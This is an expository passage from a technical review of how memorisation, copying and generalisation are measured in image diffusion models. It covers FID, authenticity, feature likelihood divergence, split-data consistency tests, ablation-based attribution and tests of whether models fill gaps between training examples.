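In supervised learning, a gap between training and held-out performance reveals overfitting. The same idea fails for FID because of the triangle inequality. Let G be the outputs, T the training images and H the held-out images, and let d be the square root of FID, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The direct route from G to T cannot be longer than the route through H, so d(G, T) ≤ d(G, H) + d(H, T). The same holds with T and H exchanged, and the two statements together give

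|d(G, T) − d(G, H)| ≤ d(T, H)

The right-hand side depends only on the two sets of real images. Both come from the same source, so if they are large they have nearly the same mean and covariance, and the gap must be small whatever the model does. A model that copies the training set has the largest gap the inequality allows, because d(G, T) is zero and d(G, H) equals d(T, H), but even this gap is small. The argument relies on FID comparing only the mean and covariance of each set. A distance that matched images one by one would put T and H far apart, because they share no images.

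In 2026, Marion and Wu measured the effect by training a U-Net, a convolutional network common in image diffusion, with 92 million parameters on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Throughout training they recorded the copy rate, using the 0.6 cutoff on SSCD similarity, and two distances between outputs and real images, FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The latter projects both sets of features onto many directions and compares the sorted values along each. The model at first produced new images and later near-copies. As copying began, the held-out denoising loss diverged from the training loss, but each distance was still nearly the same whether measured against training or held-out images.

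The two distances also fell, rose and fell again during the run, against both reference sets. Marion and Wu suspected that the model was learning coarse and fine features at different speeds, but they found no pattern when they split the loss by noise level, and they did not see the rise in similar experiments on ImageNet. The rise is the same for training and held-out images, so it is not a sign of copying, but a tester who looked only at FID could easily misread it.

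### Precision, recall and authenticity

Precision and recall measure two parts of fidelity. Precision is the share of outputs that fall inside the region occupied by real data, and recall is the share of real examples that fall inside the region occupied by outputs. A model that draws only tabby cats can have high precision, but its recall is low if the data also contain calico cats.

These measures ignore how often each kind of image appears. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, give the example of a model that covers every kind of cat in the data but mostly draws a rare breed, and still gets perfect precision and recall. They refine both measures by checking whether outputs fall in the most typical 10 per cent of the data, the most typical 20 per cent, and so on. The resulting curves are ideal only if the real and generated distributions are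 equal. But they point out that a model can achieve perfect fidelity and diversity by resampling its training data.

They therefore add a third measure, authenticity. It treats the model's outputs as a mixture in which a share A is new and the remaining 1 − A are training examples with a little noise added. In the usual estimate, an output counts as authentic if it is further from its nearest training example than that example is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. This test can mistake new outputs for copies and copies for new outputs. If an isolated training image is 9 units from its nearest neighbour, a new output 7 units away from it counts as a copy. If a training image has an exact duplicate, its nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so a slightly blurred copy of it counts as authentic.

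### Tests with three sets of images

A more direct approach uses held-out images to establish how close outputs should be to the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measure the distance from each output and each held-out image to its nearest training image. If the model has learned the true distribution, then when an output is paired with a held-out image, the output should be further away in half of all pairs. A fraction well below half suggests copying.

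For example, suppose three outputs lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from the training set, and three held-out images lie at 3, 5 and 6. The output is further away than the held-out image in only one of the nine pairs (4 against 3). The expected count is 4.5 with a standard deviation of √(3 × 3 × 7 / 12) = 2.29, so the standardised score is (1 − 4.5) / 2.29 = −1.5. Meehan and colleagues use this score with more than 20 images in each set, and treat values far below zero as copying and values far above zero as underfitting.

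A model can copy in one region and underfit in another, and the two effects can cancel in an overall score. Meehan and colleagues found a generator of handwritten digits that scored −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. They therefore divide the images into clusters, compute the score in each cluster and average the results to get C_T. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) defines a detector that estimates the rate of copying from only the training set and the model's outputs, without held-out images.

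Rare copies barely affect a test based on typical distances. If 1 per cent of 10,000 outputs are copies and the others are perfect draws from the true distribution, an output is further from the training data than a held-out image in 49.5 per cent of pairs instead of 50. With 10,000 held-out images, the score is about −1.2, and a score that low occurs by chance about one time in nine.

Stein and colleagues tested C_T and authenticity by replacing the training set with a test set that the models had never seen. A measure of copying should have changed sharply, since the models could not have copied from the test set, but both measures gave nearly the same results as before. Stein and colleagues suspect that C_T mostly responds to a narrowing of the range of outputs and authenticity to image quality. C_T plausibly responds this way because typical images have close neighbours in the training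 set, so a model that produces only typical images gets small distances without copying.

### Feature likelihood divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues designed feature likelihood divergence (FLD) to combine fidelity, diversity and novelty in one number. It has four steps.

1. Map all images to feature vectors, normally with DINOv2.
2. Place a Gaussian bump on each generated image. Together the bumps form an estimate of the model's distribution.
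3. Adjust the width of each bump separately to make the training images as probable as possible.
4. Compute how probable the held-out images are under the resulting distribution.

If an output is a near-copy of a training image, the best width for the bump centred on it is close to zero, because a narrow spike there makes the training image extremely probable. The spike adds almost no probability at the held-out images, so copies worsen the score. The score is −(100/d) times the logarithm of the held-out probability, minus a constant that makes an ideal generator score zero, where d is the number of features. Lower scores are better. The FLD gap is the score on training images minus the score on held-out images, and a negative gap indicates overfitting.

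To test the measure, Jiralerspong and colleagues took CIFAR-10 outputs from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and gradually replaced them with training images. They altered the outputs and training images in the same way, for example by blurring or cropping them, so that quality stayed roughly constant while copying increased. The FLD gap was the only measure that detected copying under every alteration. The gap in FID was small and erratic, and authenticity caught only some of the copies. C_T detected copying only when copies made up a large share of the sample, and it missed the most heavily altered copies.

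The overall FLD score is less useful for detecting copying. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that fidelity affects it most, diversity less and novelty least, unless every output is a copy. A model can therefore improve its score by producing sharper images while copying more. Several results in their comparison of existing generators are also hard to interpret as measurements of copying. In the table, FID uses DINOv2 features and held-out images, and its values are much larger than with Inception features.

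| Generator and data | FID | Precision | Recall | Authentic outputs | C_T | FLD | FLD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN-Mod, CIFAR-10 | 1143 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 72% | 26 | 24.22 | 0.10 |
| PFGM++, CIFAR-10 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 84% | 33 | 4.58 | −0.35 |
| RQ-Transformer, ImageNet | 213 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 86% | 125 | 11.55 | −0.53 |
| DiT-XL-2, ImageNet | 62 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 66% | 23 | 1.98 | −0.99 |

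ACGAN-Mod, an older GAN, had the worst FID of the eight CIFAR-10 generators but the highest precision. C_T was positive for every generator, which indicates underfitting, but Jiralerspong and colleagues found near-copies in the outputs of the CIFAR-10 models they inspected. On ImageNet, DiT-XL-2, a large diffusion model, had the lowest authenticity and the most negative FLD gap. But when Stein and colleagues searched its outputs directly, they found no conclusive pixel-level copies, and less than 0.5 per cent of the outputs closely reproduced the content of a training image.

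Stein and colleagues recommend reporting a distance computed with DINOv2 features to measure overall quality and a copy rate from a direct search to measure novelty. The search takes a lot of work and its threshold needs tuning, but no automatic measure they tested could replace it.

### The gap in denoising loss

The denoising loss compares each estimate with a known clean image, so it can register a difference between training and held-out images that FID misses. The tester computes the loss for each set separately at a chosen noise level. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, express the difference relative to the training loss:

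G(σ) = (L_held-out(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

At low noise, the exact denoiser has a much larger error on held-out examples than on training examples. Suppose again that the training examples are −1, 0 and 1, with a held-out example at 0.5 and a noise level of 0.1. The denoiser almost always maps a noisy copy of a training example back to that example, and its average squared error is below one millionth. It usually maps a noisy copy of the held-out example to 0 or 1, and its average squared error is about 0.21. At very high noise the gap disappears, because the estimate is close to the mean of the data in both cases.

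The gap between training and held-out loss opens before copying becomes widespread, and Marion and Wu take the time when the two losses separate as the memorisation time. But held-out loss is a poor guide to image quality. Classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the effect of a prompt or class label, makes images look better while making held-out data less probable under the model.

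Kaiser and Kollmann measured the gap between held-out and training loss in Karras and colleagues' EDM models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in the successor, EDM2, on ImageNet. They used 8,192 images at each of 64 noise levels and gave each image the same noise pattern in every test. The gap appeared in all the models and grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels, where the held-out loss began to rise with enough training while the training loss continued to fall.

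They use "structural memorisation" to mean any systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen images, whether or not any output is a copy. To look for it during sampling, they stopped runs at intermediate noise levels and computed the denoiser's estimate of the final image. They then used DINOv2 features to compare this estimate with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar held-out images of the same class. For an EDM2 model on ImageNet, the estimates were more similar to the training images. This difference increased with longer training and larger models, but similarity to the held-out images did not decrease in any setting they tested. The models therefore became both more faithful and more biased towards their training data.

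The experiment does not connect the bias to copying in finished images, and Kaiser and Kollmann leave open both that question and the bias's effect on privacy. They also caution that the size of the bias may depend on the choice of features and reference images. The loss gap is firmer evidence, because Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of difference in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* to identify CIFAR-10 training images that their models did not reproduce.

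### Artificial data with a formula

All these difficulties arise because the true distribution is unknown, so a researcher can avoid them by generating the training data from a known distribution. Kaiser and Kollmann placed training and held-out points alternately around a circle. An output on the circle midway between two training points is new and correct, one on a training point is a copy, and one at the centre is new and wrong.

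They could also write down a denoiser with an adjustable error δ. It treats the training points as uncertain by a random shift with standard deviation δ, which gives

D_δ(x; σ) = (δ² x + σ² D(x; s)) / s², where s² = σ² + δ²

and D is the exact denoiser. At δ = 0 the formula returns the exact denoiser. A larger δ makes the denoiser behave as if there were more noise, and leaves more of the noisy input in the estimate. The loss gap in this model had the same shape as in EDM2, with a peak at intermediate noise. It was zero at the training points and largest midway between them, and it shrank with a larger δ or more training points. The model explains the gap better than it explains useful novelty. Its outputs are training points displaced equally in all directions, so they leave the circle as readily as they move along it.

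Artificial data can also help check the measures themselves. Meehan and colleagues placed Gaussian bumps on points from two crescent shapes and narrowed the bumps until the model was clearly copying. Of four existing tests, only one, based on nearest neighbours, detected the copying. But success on crescents or circles is weak evidence that a measure works on photographs.

### A trained model as the truth

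Researchers can use a trained model as the true distribution, which keeps the complexity of images. In *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on CIFAR-10, then trained students on between 64 and 65,536 images generated by the teacher. A student has learned the true distribution if it behaves like the teacher, and has memorised its training set if it behaves like the exact denoiser for that set.

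To compare two models, they start both from the same noise, follow the deterministic sampling equation and compare the resulting images in SSCD features. The probability flow distance is the root-mean-square difference over 10,000 starting points:

PFD(p, q) = √(average over x of ‖Ψ(Φ_p(x)) − Ψ(Φ_q(x))‖²)

Here x is the starting noise, Φ_p(x) is the image that the sampler for distribution p produces from it, and Ψ computes the features. Each distribution determines a single sampling path from every starting point. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the feature step, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The distance can also compare two models trained on separate sets of real images, without a teacher.

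As the students' training sets grew from about 1,000 images, their outputs came to resemble the teacher's, and the distance to the teacher fell steadily. FID, its DINOv2 version and the training and held-out losses did not track this improvement. The distance also showed that a student trained on 4,096 images got worse with further training. Its outputs resembled the teacher's after 85 passes through the data but not after 500.

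The teacher's distribution is a convenient but biased reference. The teacher makes errors, and a perfect student would reproduce them. The teacher and students are also all U-Nets, so any inductive bias of the architecture shapes both the true distribution and the students' estimates of it. A student may therefore need fewer examples to recover the teacher's distribution than to recover the distribution of photographs.

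### Images with attributes that can be counted

A researcher can also build training images from a few attributes and check only those attributes in the model's output. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) borrowed this approach from cognitive psychology in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*. Diffusion models were not yet popular, and they tested GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. Their training sets contained 100,000 to a million images but no more than 500 combinations of attribute values, so every permitted combination appeared many times. Any departure from those combinations therefore came from the model's inductive bias, not from a shortage of data.

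In one experiment, every training image contained the same number of coloured dots, in random positions and colours. Models trained on images with six dots produced images with between four and nine. The counts centred on the correct number but tended slightly to exceed it, and they varied more when the training images had more dots. Rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders gave the same pattern. Human judges counted the objects. A picture with seven dots is new but breaks the rule of the training set, and a search for copies of training images would not have detected the error.

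Other images showed a disc that was partly red. When the red share was the same in every training image, the outputs' red shares formed a bell curve around that value, narrower at 10 and 90 per cent than at 50. When half the training discs were 30 per cent red and half were 90 per cent red, the outputs formed two separate bell curves. When the values were 30 and 40 per cent, the curves merged, and the most common output was about 35 per cent red, a value that no training image had. Varying the disc's other attributes did little beyond slightly widening the curves.

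Zhao and colleagues then tested combinations of features. The discs had five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, which gives about 2,000 combinations, and the training set contained between 10 and 400 of them. A second dataset showed three handwritten digits side by side, and its training set contained between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers. The researchers counted a combination as generated if the model produced it at least a tenth as often as it would if its output were spread evenly over the training combinations. They defined recall as the share of training combinations that the model generated, and precision as the share of generated combinations that were in the training set.

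Recall stayed high throughout, but precision was nearly perfect with 10 to 20 training combinations and fell as more were added. With about 100 training combinations, the models produced many new ones. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference.

One test used scenes of two objects, in a smaller version with 16 possible pairings of shapes and colours and a larger one with 81. In the smaller version's training data, a torus with a cone always appeared in blue and red, and the model only occasionally gave them other colours. In the larger version's training data, a cone with a cylinder appeared in only two of nine colour pairs, but the model generated all nine almost equally often. The model generated each shape pair about as often as it appeared in training, so the new colour pairs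 replaced some of the old ones.

Low precision here is a success if the missing combinations were possible but absent from the sample, and a failure if they were impossible. Zhao and colleagues use black swans as an example of the second case, although black swans do exist in Australia. A model trained only on photographs of European swans would have no data showing this.

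## Comparing models trained on different examples

A trained teacher provides a known correct answer, but only for images that the teacher generated. With real images, a tester can instead check whether a model's output depends on which examples it was trained on. A model that copies would produce something else if it had been trained on other images of the same kind, while a model that has learned the source distribution would produce the same image. The test has five steps.

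1. Remove near-duplicates from a collection and divide the rest at random into two sets with no image in common.
2. Train one model on each set, with the same settings.
3. Start both models from the same noise and sample deterministically. If the sampler adds fresh noise, give both runs the same draws.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other.
5. Compare each output with the nearest image in its own training set.

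The shared noise matters because two models that have learned the same distribution must turn the same noise into the same image, as with the probability flow distance. The exact denoiser cannot pass this test. For example, if one training set consists of the points −1, 0 and 1 and the other of −0.5 and 0.5, the two exact solutions end at least 0.5 apart whatever noise they start from.

| The two outputs | Nearest training image | Reading |
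|---|---|---|
| Different | Near-copy | Each model memorised its own set |
| Different | No near-copy | The outputs are new but may still depend on the particular examples |
| Nearly identical | No near-copy | The output does not depend on the particular examples |
| Nearly identical | Near-copy | Both sets contain the same image, or the data hardly vary |

### Two halves of a face collection

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, ran this test on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They first removed images whose pixel values had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to those of another image. They then trained pairs of U-Nets with 7.6 million parameters on separate sets of between 1 and 100,000 images, and compared the outputs using the same similarity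 measure.

With up to 100 images, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the images in either set. As the sets grew, the outputs the two networks generated from the same noise became more similar to each other and less similar to their nearest training images.

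Even at 100,000 images, the two networks did not always agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one starting point from which they produced different faces. The two runs stayed together until about the middle of sampling and then separated. The three-point example is similarly sensitive near a dividing point, where a tiny difference between two denoisers sends the runs to different ends.

The number of images needed for convergence depends on the data and the network. A plain convolutional network with 700,000 parameters converged on 20,000 photographs of bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels. In an intermediate case, the U-Nets trained on 100 bedroom images at 80 by 80 pixels assembled pictures from patches of several training images. A test that compares whole images could easily score such pictures as new.

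Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the test on FFHQ, another collection of faces, with 30,000 images in each set. They trained both a U-Net and a transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Over 512 starting points, models trained on separate sets produced outputs that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. In further runs with training sets of 300 to 30,000 images, models trained on up to 1,000 images largely reproduced them. With 3,000 or more, outputs were about as far from the model's own training set as from the other one.

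### Different architectures, same noise

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues compared seven diffusion models that were all trained on CIFAR-10 but differed in architecture, noise schedule, training loss and sampler. Their reproducibility score, estimated from 10,000 starting points, is the share from which two models produce images with an SSCD similarity above 0.6. Every pair scored at least 0.7.

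Models trained on the same images can agree with or without copying those images, depending on the size of the training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained on very few images, the models agreed because they all approximated the exact denoiser and copied the same examples. The agreement weakened as the training set grew, then returned at larger sizes, where the models produced new images. A high agreement score therefore doesn't show that the outputs are new unless they are also compared with the training images.

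GANs and VAEs scored poorly, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models do not capture the underlying distribution well. Wang and colleagues explain the scores better by noting that a GAN turns a random vector into an image, and rotating all the random vectors changes which image each one gives but not the distribution of outputs. Two GANs could therefore both learn the distribution perfectly and still give different images for every vector. The test works for diffusion models because their distribution fixes the path from noise to image, but it is of little use for generators without that property.

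### Removing one example at a time

Splitting the data replaces every example at once. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked a narrower question: would a particular output change if one example had been missing from the training set? They generate an image, remove one unit of training data, and generate again with the same noise and prompt. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The largest change that any single removal causes is the counterfactual radius of the output:

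radius(y) = maximum over units i of distance(y, yᵢ)

where y is the original output and yᵢ is the output without unit i. A small radius means that no single unit was responsible for the image.

Computing this by retraining would require a new model for every unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this by training an ensemble of networks, each on a different part of the data, and averaging their estimates at every sampling step. They use every unit to train the same number of networks, but no two units share the same combination of networks. With four networks and two networks per unit, this allows up to six units.

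| Unit | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

To remove unit A, they drop networks 1 and 2. Networks 3 and 4 were not trained on A, but together they were trained on all the other units. Few networks are needed because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each network added. In an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), most ensembles had 22 members. If each unit is used to train 11 of 22 networks, there are 705,432 possible combinations, far more than the 162,770 images in the largest training set of the 2026 study.

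The 2026 study used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections of digits, clothing, objects, faces and artworks. It also included 24 single models trained on the same sets, to check that the ensembles behave like ordinary diffusion models. The FIDs of the ensembles and single models rarely differed by much more than a factor of two in either direction. The ensembles did relatively worse on small sets, where their images were blurred, and relatively better on large ones.

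Dai and Gifford found that the average radius fell as a power of the training set size, and they call this attribution decay. The fitted curve explained 85 per cent of the variation between ensembles when they measured change in pixels, and 59 per cent when they used features from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The radius also fell when a unit was a person or an artist. In a set of 3,731 black-and-white digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever training image was missing.

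A larger training set also makes each removed image a smaller fraction of the whole, which could produce the decay by itself. Dai and Gifford therefore divided digits into 96 units and enlarged the training set from 256 to 8,192 images without changing the number of units, so that each removal took away the same fraction of the data. The radius still fell, and it also fell when every image was seen equally often during training.

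The ensemble itself could distort the measurement. Averaging many networks smooths out their individual quirks, so an ensemble may depend less on single examples than one network does. Removing a unit also discards every network that saw it, which can change the output even if the unit was irrelevant. Dai and Gifford checked the result by retraining 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 digits, leaving out either one image or none each time. The radius again fell with the larger set. This is good evidence that ablation did not create the effect, but the most striking results occur with much larger training sets than the ones they checked.

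### Similar images that had no influence

The study also casts doubt on treating the most similar training image as the source of an output. Dai and Gifford attributed each output to its nearest training image, removed that image's unit and generated again. If the removed image was still the nearest match to the new output, it could not have been the cause. To correct for matches that change by accident, they divided the rate at which matches survived this removal by the rate at which they survived removal of a random unit. If 60 of 100 matches survive removal of the supposed source and 80 survive removal of a random unit, the false attribution rate is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

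This rate rose with the size of the training set. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, one output's nearest match was a fifteenth-century painting, *Man in Prayer*, and removing the works of Robert Campin, one of its two possible painters, changed the output substantially. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, another output's nearest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work barely changed the output.

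A model can copy its training data and still have a small radius. If a training set contains a hundred copies of one photograph, each counted as a separate unit, a model can reproduce the photograph exactly and have a radius near zero, because removing any one copy leaves 99 others. Many of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* were heavily duplicated, so they would probably count as unattributable in a test that removes one image at a time. Splitting the data has the same weakness if copies land in both sets, which is why Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed near-duplicates first. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes attribution decay, and that deduplication might make outputs easier to attribute.

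In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without any of Hockney's work in its training data. Dai called such cases speculative but thought it possible if traces of the painting, such as parodies, remained in the data. A copyright claim normally requires access to the original, so Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could serve as a defence. Dai finds this ironic: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." The argument applies only to single units, since removing many related works together may well change an output that no single removal would change.

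### How much a sample reveals about its model

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (October 2026), Pai, Stančević and colleagues measure how much a model's samples depend on its training set with a single quantity, model information. Suppose someone trains many models on different random training sets, picks one at random and shows you one of its samples. Model information is the mutual information between the sample and the model, or how much the sample reduces, on average, your uncertainty about which model produced it. If the choice of training set is the only source of randomness in training, model information also equals the mutual information between the sample and the training set.

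When two models are equally likely and never produce the same image, one sample identifies the model and carries log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of information about which model produced it. If the two equally likely models have the same distribution, a sample carries no such information. If the first produces a striped fish 90 per cent of the time and the second does so 10 per cent of the time, and both otherwise produce spotted fish, a sample carries 0.37 nats.

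Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images. Pai and colleagues show that here it can be computed from the networks' own scores. In terms of the denoiser, their formula becomes

information = ∫ (1/σ³) × average of ‖D_model(x; σ) − D_mix(x; σ)‖² dσ

The average is over models and over noisy versions of their samples. D_mix is the mean of the models' denoisers, each weighted by the probability that the noisy point x came from that model. The formula measures how far the models' estimates scatter around this mean and adds this up over all noise levels.

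They trained U-Nets of four sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. For each combination of model size and number of images, they trained four models on independently drawn sets, using two to compute the mixture and two to evaluate the difference. On a collection of clothing images, using ten models instead of four gave almost the same estimates.

Model information was high and nearly constant while the models memorised, then dropped around a critical training set size, which was larger for larger networks. Beyond that size, the part that depends on the data shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training images. By the ratio rule, about half the outputs were copies at a quarter of the critical size, and copying stopped just above the critical size. Total model information levelled off above zero because the estimate stays positive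 even when all the models train on the same images. Pai and colleagues attribute this remainder to differences between training runs and to bias in the estimator.

They then fitted the curve to the three smaller networks and used it to predict the results for the largest one trained on 250,000 images, more than in any training set used for the fit. The measured information was within 7 per cent of the prediction and FID within 15 per cent, and there were no copies, as predicted. However, ImageNet has about 1.27 million images, so two random sets of 250,000 share about a fifth of their images, which may account for some of the agreement at that size.

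FID also rose briefly just after copying stopped, when the samples were new but blurred. A model can therefore stop copying before it has learned enough to generate sharp images.

### Errors that two models share

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance between models, and state that this definition does not measure bias. Variance is how far models trained on different sets scatter around their average, and bias is how far that average lies from the truth. Pai and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the score splits into exactly these two parts, and model information measures only the variance. Suppose the correct value is 0 and two models return 0.9 and 1.1. Their average squared error is 1.01, of which 1 comes from bias and 0.01 from variance, and comparing the models detects only the 0.01.

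A model that returned a grey square from every start would agree perfectly with its twin. Wang and colleagues provide a more realistic case, a linear predictor that uses nothing from the training set except its mean and covariance. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation s, it turns starting noise x_T at noise level σ_T into

output = μ + s (x_T − μ) / √(s² + σ_T²)

Any two large random halves of the data have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the predictor gives nearly the same image for both. For example, if one half has mean brightness 0.50 and standard deviation 0.20, and the other has 0.51 and 0.21, starting from noise one standard deviation above zero gives a brightness of about 0.70 for the first and 0.72 for the second. On faces, the predictor's images from the two halves matched more closely than the deep networks' did, although it cannot represent anything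 about a face beyond pairwise relations between pixels.

The outputs predicted by the linear theory also resembled those of the networks, so some of the networks' agreement comes from simple statistics such as the mean and variance. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less. These statistics explain only part of the agreement, because outputs nearer to the linear prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24), and the networks differed from one another much more than the linear theory predicts.

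The same theory shows how limited data can push every model in the same wrong direction. With few examples, the linear denoiser behaves on average as if the noise variance were κ instead of σ². If the data have variance 1 in each of d directions and there are n examples, κ satisfies

κ − σ² = (d/n) × κ / (1 + κ)

With as many examples as directions and σ² = 0.01, κ is about 0.105. The denoiser then keeps 1/(1 + κ), or 90 per cent, of a point's deviation from the mean, whereas the correct one keeps 99 per cent. With ten times as many examples, κ falls to about 0.011 and the error almost disappears. The deep networks showed a similar pull towards the mean. With 3,000 training images, their faces looked like the average face and had smoother skin and backgrounds. The outputs did not vary as much as the data until there were about 30,000 training images.

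More data does not remove every error that networks share. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 images of discs that differed in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disc and of the background. At low noise, the best possible denoiser leaves noise only in the five directions in which the images vary. The network also left noise in other directions, with wave-like patterns along the disc's edge and across the background. In another experiment, they shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same way for every image. The best possible denoiser does equally well on shuffled and normal faces because it can undo the shuffle, but the network did much worse on the shuffled ones. A second network trained on other discs or other shuffled faces would probably make the same errors.

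When the true distribution is known, a tester can measure a model's bias directly. In their teacher-student experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that larger students had less bias and more variance. A smaller student could therefore be more consistent between training sets than a larger one, even though it is further from the teacher on average. Ranking the two by agreement alone would then favour the smaller student.

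Agreement between different architectures makes an error specific to one of them less likely, but the models still share a loss function, a training set and that set's omissions. The agreement can also be limited to ordinary sampling. When Zhang and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 models to fill in missing parts of images, U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two kinds dropped sharply. They suspect that this procedure gives the networks noisy images unlike any in training, where the data no longer determine the output, so it depends on the architecture.

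## Testing whether gaps between examples are filled

Comparing two models doesn't show whether either of them fills gaps in the data, because nobody knows where the gaps in a collection of photographs are. A tester can get around this by making one:

1. Choose an attribute that varies by degrees, such as the strength of a smile, and score every example on it.
2. Delete the examples in a middle band, and check the rest for mislabelled or borderline examples that belong in the band.
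3. Train the model on what remains and generate samples.
4. Score the samples with a classifier, after checking on real examples from the deleted band that the classifier can recognise them.
5. Search the training set for near-copies of the samples that fall in the band, in case some of the deleted examples leaked through.

The exact denoiser would leave the band empty, because it returns only training examples.

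### Faces without half-smiles

Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, ran this test on CelebA. (A DDPM, or denoising diffusion probabilistic model, is the standard diffusion model with a stochastic sampler.) CelebA labels each face only as smiling or not smiling, so the researchers had to find the half-smiles themselves. They trained a classifier on the whole collection and kept the images on which it confidently agreed with the label. They then trained five more classifiers on random subsets of these images and kept only the faces on which all five confidently agreed. They set the thresholds so that the classifiers made no false identifications on 200 hand-labelled faces. They inspected 500 of the remaining faces in each class, judged them all clearly smiling or clearly not smiling, and used the 60,000 most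 extreme faces as the training set.

Some half-smiles may still have passed the filter. If each of the five classifiers were wrong 15 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong about one image in 13,000, or about five in 60,000. The classifiers learned from similar data and probably share some mistakes, so the true number may be higher.

Without guidance, the trained model left the gap empty, and its samples were as extreme as the training faces. To fill the gap, Deschenaux and colleagues changed the sampling procedure. Ordinary classifier guidance adds to the score the direction in which a classifier's probability for one class rises. They added the directions for both classes at once. If p is the probability of a smile, the added term is

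λ(∇ log p + ∇ log(1 − p)) = λ (1 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)) ∇p

where λ is the guidance strength. The term pushes towards more of a smile when p is below one half and towards less when p is above it, so every sample moves towards the point where the classifier gives even odds. This classifier also learned only from extreme faces.

The researchers scored 10,000 samples with a separate classifier. They measured how far the scores were from an even spread between 0 and 1 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfectly even spread.

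| Faces | Training images | Divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 60,000 | 3.17 |
| Samples without guidance | 60,000 | 3.50 |
| Samples guided towards both classes | 60,000 | 0.61 |
| Samples guided towards both classes | 30,000 | 0.84 |
| Samples guided towards both classes | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Samples guided towards both classes | 5,000 | 1.19 |

The guided samples in the table used a strength of 30. A strength of 75 lowered the divergence to 0.19 but produced more images with visible flaws. The method also worked for age, with training on the 7,000 oldest and 15,000 youngest faces, and for hair colour, with training on only blond and black hair. It also worked with a transformer in place of the U-Net, but the models did poorly at filling gaps in the rotation of three-dimensional objects.

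An intermediate score doesn't always mean an intermediate attribute. In the hair experiment, 28 of 10,000 unguided samples scored between 0.2 and 0.8. Most of them showed brown hair, so the model filled the gap slightly even without guidance, but others showed blond hair in dim light or black hair in bright light. For smiles, Deschenaux and colleagues also compared the samples with the 10,000 CelebA faces whose smile scores were nearest to 0.5. The FID was 12.7 for unguided samples and 14.9 for guided ones, so by this measure guidance took the samples further from real half-smiles. The researchers suspect that the Inception network used to compute FID struggles with such subtle differences. The clearest evidence for the half-smiles is still the samples themselves, which look like mildly smiling people.

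To check for copying, the researchers used CLIP features to find the training images nearest to each sample. The model trained on 5,000 faces appeared to copy some of them, while the models trained on more faces did not. CLIP is a weak copy detector, but a handful of half-smiles that leaked into the training data could fill a large part of the band only if the model reproduced them repeatedly, which would be easy to see.

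An artificial dataset rules out leaks. Each image showed one white circle on a black background, always in the left or right fifth. With guidance towards both sides, 78 per cent of samples had a circle in the middle, where the training images had none, and about 4 per cent had either no circle or two circles. The share in the middle varied a lot between runs and exceeded 90 per cent when the guidance classifier changed smoothly across the gap. The classifier therefore supplies much of the interpolation. These experiments show that the learned score can turn guidance towards the gap into a realistic picture, which is a weaker result than filling the gap in ordinary sampling.

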